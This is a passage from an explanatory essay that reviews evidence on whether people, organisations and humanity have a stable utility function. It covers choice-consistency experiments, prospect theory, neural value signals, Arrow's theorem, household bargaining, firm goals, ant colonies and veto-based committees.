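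McNamara and colleagues proved with their model that a circle of preferences can be the best policy, so an observer who sees a circle cannot conclude from that alone that the animal is not maximising anything. They did not show that any particular animal prefers in a circle for this reason. An experimenter could test this by changing how long the foods remain. In the example, if C disappeared after one minute instead of three, the animal could no longer eat both A and C. Once it had learned this, it should take C over A, and the circle should become an ordinary ranking with C first, B second and A last. If the circle remained after ample experience, that would count against the explanation.

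For the worms, the best-supported explanation is still the interference inside the AWA neurons. Selection might have favoured that interference, or it might be a harmless side effect of using one pair of neurons to detect many smells. Researchers could look for a benefit by checking whether TT indicates something different, such as worse food or more danger, where DA is also present in nature.

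## Do human beings have a stable utility function?

People are easier to test than worms or starlings because they can answer dozens of questions in an hour, put a price on something they did not choose, and come back years later. A stable utility function would have to fit all the choices a person makes in one sitting, and fit equally well when the same options are described differently and as the person grows older. People are fairly consistent within a sitting, but less consistent when the descriptions change or years pass.

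### Twenty-five budgets in one sitting

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person received 25 budgets online and, for each one, divided points between a blue account and a red one, knowing that the computer would pick one account at random and pay only what was in it. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one budget to the next. Putting everything into the cheaper account gave the highest average payment, while putting equal numbers of points in both removed the risk.

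Participants were much more consistent than simulated people who chose at random, but most contradicted themselves at least once. Their average efficiency index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for the simulated people, all of whom violated GARP. Choi and colleagues report that about 23 percent of the real participants had no violations, and 45 percent scored above 0.95, the threshold Varian had suggested.

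Households also had 15 to 19 percent more wealth on average when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher. Choi and colleagues took this as evidence that the index measures a general ability to make good decisions. The study was correlational, but the link barely changed when they controlled for past income, willingness to take risks, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live. Controlling for scores on a short reasoning test weakened it somewhat.

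People can score high without choosing sensibly. Someone who always puts everything in the blue account scores 1, even though she often buys the more expensive of two equally likely prizes. Since both accounts had the same chance of paying, swapping their colours should make no difference. Choi and colleagues therefore added a copy of each choice with the colours swapped and recalculated the index, and the average fell to 0.733.

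*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) used three accounts and 50 budgets to test which assumption people violate most. The title refers to the economist Maurice Allais, who challenged the independence axiom in 1953. In a later version of his example, many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Each option in the second pair is a 25 percent chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, and otherwise nothing, so nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. Economists have responded with many theories that relax independence and keep the other axioms.

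Dembo and colleagues scored each person against three increasingly strict standards:

| What the choices had to fit | Participants scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Some utility function that rises with each account | 63% |
| A function that also never ranks a clearly worse gamble higher | 28% |
| Expected utility | 16% |

For 85 percent of participants, the drop from a perfect score to their score on the middle standard was larger than the further drop to their score on expected utility. Theories that relax only the independence axiom therefore address only the smaller drop. Theories of circular preferences don't explain these data any better, because everyone who violated GARP made at least one pair of choices that directly contradicted each other, not just a longer cycle.

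### The same people in a supermarket

If the index measures a general ability, people who score well in an experiment should also score well when they shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers made 22 choices between risky accounts, and the chain supplied records of the meat and vegetables they had bought over 24 months. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, and random choosers rarely reached 0.9 in either. But customers' scores in the experiment were uncorrelated with their scores in the supermarket.

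In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided money between risky accounts, between themselves and another person, and between ham and tomatoes. Their scores on these tasks did correlate, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.41. Within the supermarket, scores for different foods or different years had correlations below 0.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency consists of several skills.

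They also took the share of each budget that a person spent on each good, shuffled these shares among her budgets, and tested whether her real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. At the usual level of statistical significance, 77 percent of people passed in the risk task, but only 23 percent in the supermarket. A customer who spends nearly the same share on meat every month will look about as consistent after the shuffle as before, so failing doesn't prove that she shopped at random. But it does make a score of 0.946 weaker evidence of maximising than it appears. Two years of shopping also include changes in season, promotions and possibly taste, which a single hour in a laboratory mostly excludes.

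The scores may not even distinguish people reliably within one kind of task. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, examined eight data sets, including the Dutch one. When people repeated a task after five months, the reliability of the index was 0.51, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people. This seems to be because people differ too little: most scored high both times, and the group's average predicted a person's second score better than that person's first score did. A single session is therefore a poor way to identify good decision makers. The low reliability does not explain the link with wealth, though, because random error usually weakens correlations.

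### Choosing a bet and pricing it

People contradict themselves more systematically when an experimenter asks about the same options in two ways. Consider two bets:

- The safer bet wins $4 with a probability of 35/36 and otherwise loses $1.
- The riskier bet wins $16 with a probability of 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50.

Suppose two bets are each worth about $3.85 on average, but one is riskier. Many people choose the safer bet when they can have only one, yet ask for a higher price to sell the riskier one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, known as *preference reversal*, in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

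No single ranking of bets and sums of money allows someone to choose the safer of two bets but set a higher minimum selling price on the riskier one. If a woman's lowest selling price is $5 for the riskier bet and $4 for the safer one, she considers the riskier bet exactly as good as $5 and the safer bet exactly as good as $4. Since she prefers $5 to $4, she should choose the riskier bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding in 1979. They listed 13 possible explanations, including confusion, lack of incentives and the experimenters' being psychologists, whom participants might suspect of deceiving them. They then ran experiments with real money. To encourage honest prices, they drew an offer at random and bought the bet at that offer if it was at least the price the participant had named. A participant who asked for too much could miss a good sale,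 and one who asked for too little could sell for less than the bet was worth to her. The reversals persisted. About 70 percent of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one, while only about 13 percent of those who chose the riskier bet put a higher price on the safer one.

Economists later pointed out that this procedure guarantees honest prices only if people satisfy the independence axiom, so a reversal need not mean that preferences are circular. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used a different procedure in 1990 and traced most reversals to people putting too high a price on the riskier bet. They proposed that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. An observer could fit both answers with a function that counts "the bet when I price it" and "the bet when I choose it"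 as different options. This would not be an empty redescription, because the explanation predicts in advance which bet people will favour more when pricing than when choosing. But the function would describe how people answer questions, without settling which bet would leave them better off.

### Gains and losses

In Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory*, published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than by their total wealth. In one of their experiments, people imagined receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choosing between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more or nothing. Of this group, 84 percent took the certain gain. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, and 69 percent of them gambled.

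The final amounts are identical. Both groups chose between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so a utility function for total wealth cannot explain why most people in one group played safe and most in the other gambled. A function for changes in wealth can. Let the value of a gain be its square root, and the value of a loss be minus twice the square root of its size:

- Gaining 500 for certain is worth 22.4, and the gamble is worth half of 31.6, or 15.8. The certain gain is better.
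- Losing 500 for certain is worth −44.7, and the gamble is worth half of −63.2, or −31.6. The gamble is better.

The doubling for losses, which Kahneman and Tversky called *loss aversion*, matters when a bet could bring either a gain or a loss. An even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 is worth ½ × 12.2 − ½ × 20, or about −3.9, to this person, so she declines a bet that would make her money on average. In the full theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight.

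In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave the original choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results matched in 94 percent of the comparisons, though many effects were smaller than in 1979. The choices were hypothetical, as most of the originals were.

Some critics suspected that similar effects came from incomplete wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, a programme that will save 200 of 600 people from a disease is popular, but the same programme is unpopular if the description says that 400 will die. "200 will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so some people might take it to mean *at least* 200. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports that such effects remain when both descriptions give all the outcomes.

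Prospect theory uses a kind of utility function, which could be stable if the reference point were one of its inputs, as hunger was for the starlings. This account depends on finding the reference point without looking at the choices. For example, someone who expected a $5,000 bonus and receives $3,000 might feel that she has gained $3,000 or lost $2,000.

### Stakes, experience and noise

Many economists reply that these inconsistencies come from unfamiliar questions about small or imaginary sums. Higher stakes should make people think harder, and experience should teach them to avoid costly mistakes.

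The best evidence on the effect of experience comes from markets. John List (2003) gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectable items at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item did not affect its value to them, about half should have swapped. Professional dealers swapped nearly half the time, but ordinary visitors swapped less than a quarter of the time, as they would if giving up an item felt like a loss. Dealers may have been less attached to such items to begin with, but List also found that visitors became more willing to swap as they gained trading experience. Practice helped in the laboratory too, where participants in the larger of the first two experiments by Nitsch and colleagues became slightly more consistent the second time they did the tasks.

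The evidence on stakes is less favourable to the economists. Real payments did not remove preference reversals. Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) offered students in Nairobi bonuses worth more than a month's income for avoiding well-known errors of reasoning. The students took much longer over their answers but made nearly as many errors.

Noise explains some patterns better than others. If people slip equally often when they choose and when they name prices, the two kinds of preference reversal should be about equally common, whichever bet people really prefer. Grether and Plott found about three times as many in the expected direction. But noise can also be systematic, because people who are unsure of an answer may stay close to a default. Ryan Oprea (2024) compared lotteries with riskless "mirrors" of them. For example, if 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery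 pays the contents of one random box, while the mirror pays the average of all 100, a certain $2.50. People overvalued and undervalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, which suggests that the difficulty of the calculation causes some of what prospect theory attributes to attitudes to risk. Critics replied that many participants had misunderstood the task, and that the resemblance largely disappeared among those who had understood it from the start.

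### From one year to the next

A person can have a perfect efficiency index on two occasions even if no single utility function fits her choices on both. For example, a woman would score 1 on both days if she hated risk on Monday and always divided her points equally, then felt bold on Friday and always put everything in the cheaper account.

Researchers study whether attitudes to risk last by testing the same people more than once. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They estimated what share of the variation on each measure reflected real differences between people rather than random error. The share was 61 percent for questions about how willing people were to take risks, but only 25 percent for choices between gambles and similar tasks.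 For reports of how often people did risky things, it ranged from 91 percent for smoking to 18 percent for unethical behaviour. Different measures also agreed poorly with one another, and people's answers became less similar as the interval between tests grew.

Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) compared the three kinds of measure by using 39 measures in the same people. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, the average correlations were between 0.08 and 0.20 for measures of the same kind and between 0.03 and 0.13 for measures of different kinds. Frey and colleagues nevertheless extracted a general factor of risk preference, much as psychologists extract general intelligence from a set of tests. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor accounted for 61 percent of the variation that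 their model explained. About 100 participants came back after six months, and *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* reports a retest reliability of 0.85 for the factor, higher than for any of the choice tasks.

A person's general willingness to take risks is fairly stable over time, but it is not a utility function. It can show that Maria takes more risks than her brother, but not whether she would accept an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. Choices between gambles could show that, but they are the measure that changes most from one test to the next. They also contribute little to the general factor, which comes mostly from what people say about themselves and their habits.

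Choice tasks may be more closely related to people's behaviour when they measure the right traits. In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) gave 658 adolescents paid tasks that measured *prudence* and *temperance*. A prudent person who has to bear an extra risk would rather bear it when she is otherwise well off. A temperate person would rather keep two independent risks apart than face both at once. These traits were strongly related to the adolescents' health, addictive behaviour and handling of money, and Schneider and Sutter warn that ignoring them can give a misleading picture of how risk preferences relate to behaviour. This is evidence that choice tasks measure more than noise, but a link with present behaviour doesn't show that the preferences will last.

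Patience seems steadier than risk-taking in choice tasks. Nitsch and colleagues note that measures of *temporal discounting*, which is how much less people value a reward if they have to wait for it, seem reliable. Kris Kirby (2009), for example, found that students' discount rates correlated at about 0.7 with their rates a year earlier.

Such correlations describe only people's positions relative to one another. If everyone became half as willing to take risks between the ages of 20 and 60, the correlation could be perfect although everyone's utility function had changed. The correlation can also be low although nobody has changed, if people are very alike. If real differences between people and random error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100 ÷ (100 + 100), or 0.5. With the same error but real differences of only 5 points, it is 25 ÷ (25 + 100), or 0.2. To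 test whether one function lasts a lifetime, researchers would have to fit it to a person's choices at one age and use it to predict her choices at another.

### Does the brain store values?

If people had a utility function in their heads, neuroscientists might be able to find it. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that economic models assume a chooser compares all her options on a single scale. If brains work this way, some neurons should represent an option's value regardless of what the option is.

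In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between amounts of different juices. They inferred the juices' relative values from these choices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three of apple, for instance, a drop of grape juice is worth three of apple. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes three groups of cells they found. One group responded to the value of a particular juice on offer, another to the value of the chosen juice, and the third to which juice the monkey chose.

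Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in 2012 that human brain scans are evidence of a similar "common currency". Activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, rises with the value of food, money and other rewards. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, whose title includes the question of whether such a currency exists, mentions a study in which activity in this region tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for seeing attractive faces.

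Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv dispute this interpretation in a 2021 paper. They argue that the brain could choose without computing values, for example by learning directly which action to take in which situation or by comparing options one feature at a time. An economist could still describe the resulting choices with a utility function. They also point out that many other things vary with value. A monkey pays more attention to a large amount of its favourite juice, gets more excited about it and expects a stronger taste. A neuron that responds to any of these will seem to represent value unless the experimenter separates their effects from those of value.

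Interfering with neurons tests more directly whether they cause choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments in which electrical stimulation causally linked value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex to choices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats chose as before when researchers switched off the inner part of this region. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that earlier studies that damaged or inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex had conflicting results, and that several other regions also carry value signals and influence choice. If many regions help compare values, an animal could lose one of them and still make the comparison. The inactivation result is therefore stronger evidence against a single store of value in the inner orbitofrontal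 cortex than against the brain representing values at all.

Even if the brain compares all options on one scale at any given moment, it could rank them differently an hour later. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond less to a smell that signals a juice once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

### Keeping a human utility function

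One way to keep the utility function is to treat inconsistencies as mistakes and ask what people would choose without them. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for example, refer to the choices people would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choices alone cannot identify the mistakes, but people can help by saying which of their choices they regard as mistaken. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, then showed them where they had broken those axioms. Many changed their choices to fit. When Nitsch and colleagues simply showed people some of their earlier choices and let them make revisions, their choices did not become more consistent, perhaps because people need to see a conflict before they can correct it.

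Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) object that there may be no consistent preference underneath the mistakes. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. If we treat his sensitivity to position as an error and remove it, we still don't know which dessert he really prefers. He might not know either, even with perfect information and intelligence.

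Another approach divides the person into parts, each with its own utility function. In 1981 Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a far-sighted "planner" and a series of short-sighted "doers" who care only about the present. A student who sets her alarm for six and turns it off when it rings could be acting on the planner's preference at night and a doer's in the morning. In a version where the planner can overrule the doer through effort, getting up might be worth 10 to the planner and staying in bed 4. If the effort subtracts 5 from the value of getting up after a good night's sleep, she gets up, because 10 − 5 is more than 4. If it subtracts 8 after a bad night, she stays in bed. The model predicts her behaviour only if the amount subtracted depends on something measurable, such as how long she slept.

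It is less clear that the parts correspond to separate systems in the brain. Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004) reported that some regions responded especially to immediate rewards, as a doer might. But Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) found that activity in largely the same regions also tracked the value each person placed on delayed rewards.

Slovic and others propose instead that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. Dan Ariely and colleagues (2003) played people an unpleasant noise, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. They then asked for the lowest payment each person would accept for different lengths of the noise. Those who had first considered 50 cents asked for higher payments, but both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. Ariely and colleagues called this "coherent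 arbitrariness". Within the session, each person's answers could fit a sensible utility function, although an arbitrary number had helped to determine which one.

Chen and colleagues cite this work as one reason a consistency score may not reflect people's true preferences. They also cite Geoffroy de Clippel and colleagues (2024), who found that people whose choices fit a utility function often follow simple rules that imitate one. In the task with two accounts, "always take equal amounts" is such a rule. Someone who follows it will never violate GARP, whether she cares about avoiding risk or only wants to finish quickly. An experimenter could find out which by offering her a different kind of gamble, one where the rule doesn't apply.

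## Do organisations, or humanity as a whole, have a utility function?

Suppose three directors must choose one of three plans for their company. The first ranks the plans A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A utility function could represent each director's ranking. But if the board votes on two plans at a time, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The board's preferences form a cycle, as the worms' preferences among three smells did, so no utility function can represent them.

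The final decision then depends on the agenda. If the chair puts A against B first and then the winner against C, the board chooses C. If she starts with B against C, it chooses A, and if she starts with A against C, it chooses B. An observer who sees only the decision therefore learns more about the agenda than about the board's preferences.

### Arrow's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could reliably turn members' rankings into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions such a procedure might have to meet.

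- **Unrestricted domain.** It works whatever rankings the members have.
- **Social ordering.** It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every member prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single member's preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the members rank A and B.

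The last condition shares its name with two conditions on individual choice, but it concerns how the group's ranking responds to its members' rankings. Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options, so every organisation has to give up at least one.

A firm whose owner can overrule everyone gives up non-dictatorship, so its ranking is as consistent as the owner's. Other organisations can do without an unrestricted domain because their members' preferences follow a pattern. Suppose directors choose between a small, a medium and a large budget, and each likes a budget less the further it is from her favourite. Then nobody ranks the medium budget last, whereas in the cycle each plan was somebody's last choice. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with preferences of this kind and an odd number of voters, majority voting always produces a ranking, with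 the median voter's favourite first.

Committees that choose by awarding points violate independence, the condition that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. In the Encyclopedia's example, three voters give four points to their first choice, three to their second, and so on. One ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

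### Votes on reasons and votes on conclusions

A group can also hold contradictory beliefs. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should buy it if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay.

| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
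|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

They buy the device if they vote on the reasons, but unanimously reject it if they vote on the conclusion. List and Pettit proved that neither majority voting nor any other procedure can guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of opinions if it accepts any consistent opinions from members and treats all members alike and all propositions alike.

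Groups can avoid the contradiction, but doing so has drawbacks. They can vote only on the reasons and accept whatever conclusion follows, but members may disagree about which questions are the reasons. They can let a chair or director settle conflicts. They can also require a larger majority, which must be more than three quarters when there are four questions. The employees would then reject the pay cut but have no collective opinion on any of the three reasons, so their collective views would be consistent but incomplete.

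The same difficulty can arise over time. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority refuses, the party has to overrule that majority or revise an earlier decision, even if every member has held the same consistent opinions all year.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

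John Harsanyi proved a more positive result in 1955. If a group and all its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

An example with two business partners, Ana and Ben, shows why. Plan X has a utility of 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, plan Y has 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben, and plan Z has ½ for each. A coin toss between X and Y gives each partner an expected utility of ½, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z. The partnership must then be indifferent too, so its utility for Z is halfway between its utilities for X and Y. The same reasoning, applied to every possible gamble, shows that the partnership's utility must be a weighted sum of the partners' utilities.

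Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the axioms are too strict for a group. If the partners count equally, the sum makes X, Y and the coin toss equally good, yet many people would prefer the toss because it gives both partners a chance. A group that shares this preference violates the independence axiom.

The theorem also assumes that members agree about probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler used a duel to show why this matters. Suppose that for each of two men, winning is worth 1, losing −2 and staying at home 0, and each thinks he has an 85 percent chance of winning. Each expects a utility of 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55, so both want to fight. But one will win and the other will lose, so their utilities will sum to −1 whoever wins. A group that counts them equally and maximises expected utility would stop the duel even though both men want it.

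Finally, the theorem shows that weights exist, but not what they should be. It applies to one set of members' preferences at a time, so the weights could change whenever a member's preferences change.

### Shoppers and markets

Harsanyi assumed that the group is consistent, but when people shop for themselves, their combined purchases may be inconsistent. Suppose Ann buys only apples and Bob only oranges, and together they have $10 to spend each day. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and Bob controls $8 of the money, so they buy 2 apples and 4 oranges. On Tuesday the prices are reversed and Ann controls $8, so they buy 4 apples and 2 oranges. Each day, they could have bought the other day's bundle for $8. Their combined purchases therefore violate GARP, even though neither person's preferences changed.

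In 1953, W. M. Gorman worked out the condition under which this cannot happen, however income is divided. At any given prices, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way, whether rich or poor. Moving $100 from one person to another then leaves total purchases unchanged, and the population buys as one consumer would. If Ann would spend 50 cents of an extra dollar on food and Bob would spend 10, moving $100 from her to him reduces their combined spending on food by $40. Poorer people usually do spend more of an extra dollar on food than richer people, so Gorman's condition is unrealistic for a whole country.

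Without such a condition, individual consistency hardly restricts the market. Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied markets in which people trade goods they already own. They looked at *excess demand*, the total amount of each good that people want minus the amount they have. If everyone maximises a standard, well-behaved utility function, excess demand has no sudden jumps and stays the same if all prices double. The total value of what people want to buy also equals the total value of what they want to sell. But almost any pattern with these properties, at least while no price is close to zero, could come from some population of perfectly consistent traders. For example, demand for apples could rise with their price over some range, and several sets of prices could balance supply and demand.

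In this result, the theorist can choose everyone's tastes and possessions freely. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that if an observer also knows each person's income, market data can contradict the assumption that everyone maximises a utility function. But this tests only whether the individual traders are consistent, and the market as a whole may still have no utility function.

### Households

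Economists long treated a household as a single consumer. *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) gives a revealed-preference test for a model in which each partner has their own utility function and the two bargain. The test assumes only that they reach efficient agreements, meaning that no other affordable purchase would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. Their bargaining power can change from one purchase to the next, and the observer doesn't need to know who consumed what.

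*Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (2009) applied both models to a survey that recorded Russian households' purchases of 21 kinds of goods, with eight observations of each household between 1994 and 2003. All 108 people who lived alone satisfied GARP, but 31 of the 148 couples violated it. No couple's purchases contradicted the bargaining model. Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori had found the same pattern in Canadian data, using a method that assumes particular formulas for people's preferences.

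The violations are good evidence against treating these couples as one consumer with a fixed utility function. The bargaining model's success is less impressive because the model is hard to contradict. Cherchye and colleagues simulated couples who bought at random, and on average only 13 percent of them violated GARP, compared with 21 percent of real couples. They also tried a stricter bargaining model, in which one partner always gets 40 percent of the budget and the other 60, though they may swap shares between purchases. All the real couples passed, as did about 98 percent of the random ones. Changes in taste could also explain the couples' violations. The main evidence against this is that the people living alone showed no sign of such changes.

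### What firms aim at

Profit or market value is a simpler candidate for a firm's utility function. In 1930, Irving Fisher gave a reason why shareholders might agree on maximising market value. If they can borrow and lend freely at the same rate, the plan that makes the firm most valuable is best for all of them, whether they want to spend the money now or save it. This argument fails when shareholders also care about what the firm does, such as how much it pollutes, or face risks they can't trade away.

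Managers don't always maximise value either. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives in a 2005 paper. Some 80 percent said they would cut spending such as research and advertising to meet an earnings target, and 55 percent would delay a new project to do so, even if this cost the firm some value. These answers are hypothetical, but evidence from actual prices also suggests that firms forgo profit. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019) found that most American retail chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers in different places respond to prices differently. They estimated that this costs the median chain $16 million a year in profit. Their estimate does not include possible benefits of uniform pricing, such as a simpler system and fewer angry customers, which may offset some of the loss.

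Official statements are a poor substitute for such evidence. In 2019, 181 chief executives in the Business Roundtable, an American lobby group, signed a commitment to serve customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies who had approved signing, and almost none of those that replied said their board had approved it.

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, describes a firm as a coalition whose departments have different goals, such as steady production, high sales or low stocks. The firm often deals with these goals one at a time instead of weighing them against each other, so it may build up stocks in spring to please the sales department and run them down in autumn to please the accountants. A single utility function could fit both decisions only if it depended on which department the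 firm was trying to please. This does not settle whether competition eliminates such firms.

### How ant colonies avoid a mistake that ants make

*Temnothorax* ants live in fragile places such as hollow acorns and have to move when their nest deteriorates. In 2011 Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt gave single ants and whole colonies the same choice between two nests, each better than the other in one respect. Sometimes they added a third nest that was clearly worse than one of the first two. The third nest changed single ants' preferences between the first two, but not those of whole colonies.

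*Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how a colony chooses.

1. Scouts leave the damaged nest and search. A scout that finds a possible site inspects it.
2. If she accepts it, she leads another ant there, a slow process called tandem running. Scouts recruit faster to better sites.
3. The new ant inspects the site for herself and may start recruiting too.
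4. Once enough ants are at a site, scouts switch to carrying nestmates and brood there, which is much faster. Better sites usually reach this quorum first.

Most scouts therefore don't need to compare nests. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) modelled scouts that accept a site if it is good enough and otherwise keep searching. Suppose scouts accept nest A on 60 percent of visits, B on 40 percent and a poor nest on 10 percent. If they find A and B equally often, A gains three recruiters for every two that B gains. Adding the poor nest wastes some scouts' visits but leaves the ratio between A and B at three to two. A single ant that visits all three, however, may compare them, so the poor nest can influence her choice between A and B.

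This fits the colonies' behaviour but doesn't prove that scouts never compare nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* notes that single ants can compare nests, although a model without comparison reproduces the colonies' decisions. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, set out two models that predict different decision times. If a chooser compares options directly, two options should take longer than one. If it examines options in parallel and acts as soon as one passes a threshold, an extra option should speed it up. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, single ants take longer to move when two nests are similar than when they are different, while colonies take less time. Colonies did better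 than single ants when the options were hard to tell apart, but worse when they were easy to tell apart.

Consistency also depends on the strength of feedback. The slime moulds' strong feedback let a third food change which food won. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* attributes the ants' consistency to the weak feedback of tandem running, in which recruitment grows only in proportion to the number of recruiters. The quorum adds stronger feedback, but only after scouts have assessed the sites separately.

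The ants also have an easier problem than the three directors. A colony has something close to the unity of purpose that Okasha requires of an agent, because its workers all benefit from a good nest. They need to combine information about which nest is best. The directors disagree about what they want, so gathering more information about their options would not remove their cycle.

### Committees in which everyone has a veto

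A group can avoid cycles despite such conflicts by giving every member a veto. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes a committee that already has one pizza and accepts a different one only if no member objects. If one member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushroom, the committee keeps whichever it already has. An indifferent committee would swap in either direction, but this one refuses both swaps, so its preferences are incomplete and no ordinary utility function over pizzas represents them.

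Yet nobcan drain the committee's money by leading it through a circle of swaps, because it never accepts a pizza that any member likes less than the current one. Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options, although it may need many members. He gave financial markets as a real example. A market's total holdings depend on how wealth is divided among its traders, and the traders won't vote to redistribute it. Two markets with the same prices but different histories can therefore respond differently to the same offer.

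Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such committees are. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares with the argument that the members could do better by signing a contract. Suppose John and David assign these utilities:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

They are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, someone will offer pepperoni. John would veto the first swap and David the second, so they would keep what they had, and their utility would average 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If they agree beforehand not to use these vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and the averages rise to 2 for John and 2.5 for David. The contract also completes their preferences, with pepperoni first, anchovy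 second and mushroom last.

When the two swaps are not equally likely, Wentworth and Lorell choose at random which vetoes the members give up, with the odds set so that both still gain. They acknowledge that the argument needs more work if members have different beliefs about future offers, and that bargaining might break down. Members also need a way to enforce the contract, since John will want his veto back once the anchovies arrive. The argument gives committees a reason to become more like a single utility maximiser, but doesn't show that existing committees or markets have done so.

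### Humanity

Humanity has no procedure for making choices as a whole, unlike a company, whose board votes, or an ant colony, which collectively picks a new nest. The United Nations comes closest, but its members are states, and most General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Treating whatever humanity brings about as its choice can attribute to it a preference that none of its members hold. Suppose 100 villages share a sea, and each village that overfishes gains 3 but reduces every village's payoff, including its own, by 0.1. Each village does better by overfishing, whatever the others do, but if all of them do it, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, compared with 0 if none do. An observer who inferred a utility function from this result would conclude that the villages together prefer an empty sea, although every one of them prefers a full one.

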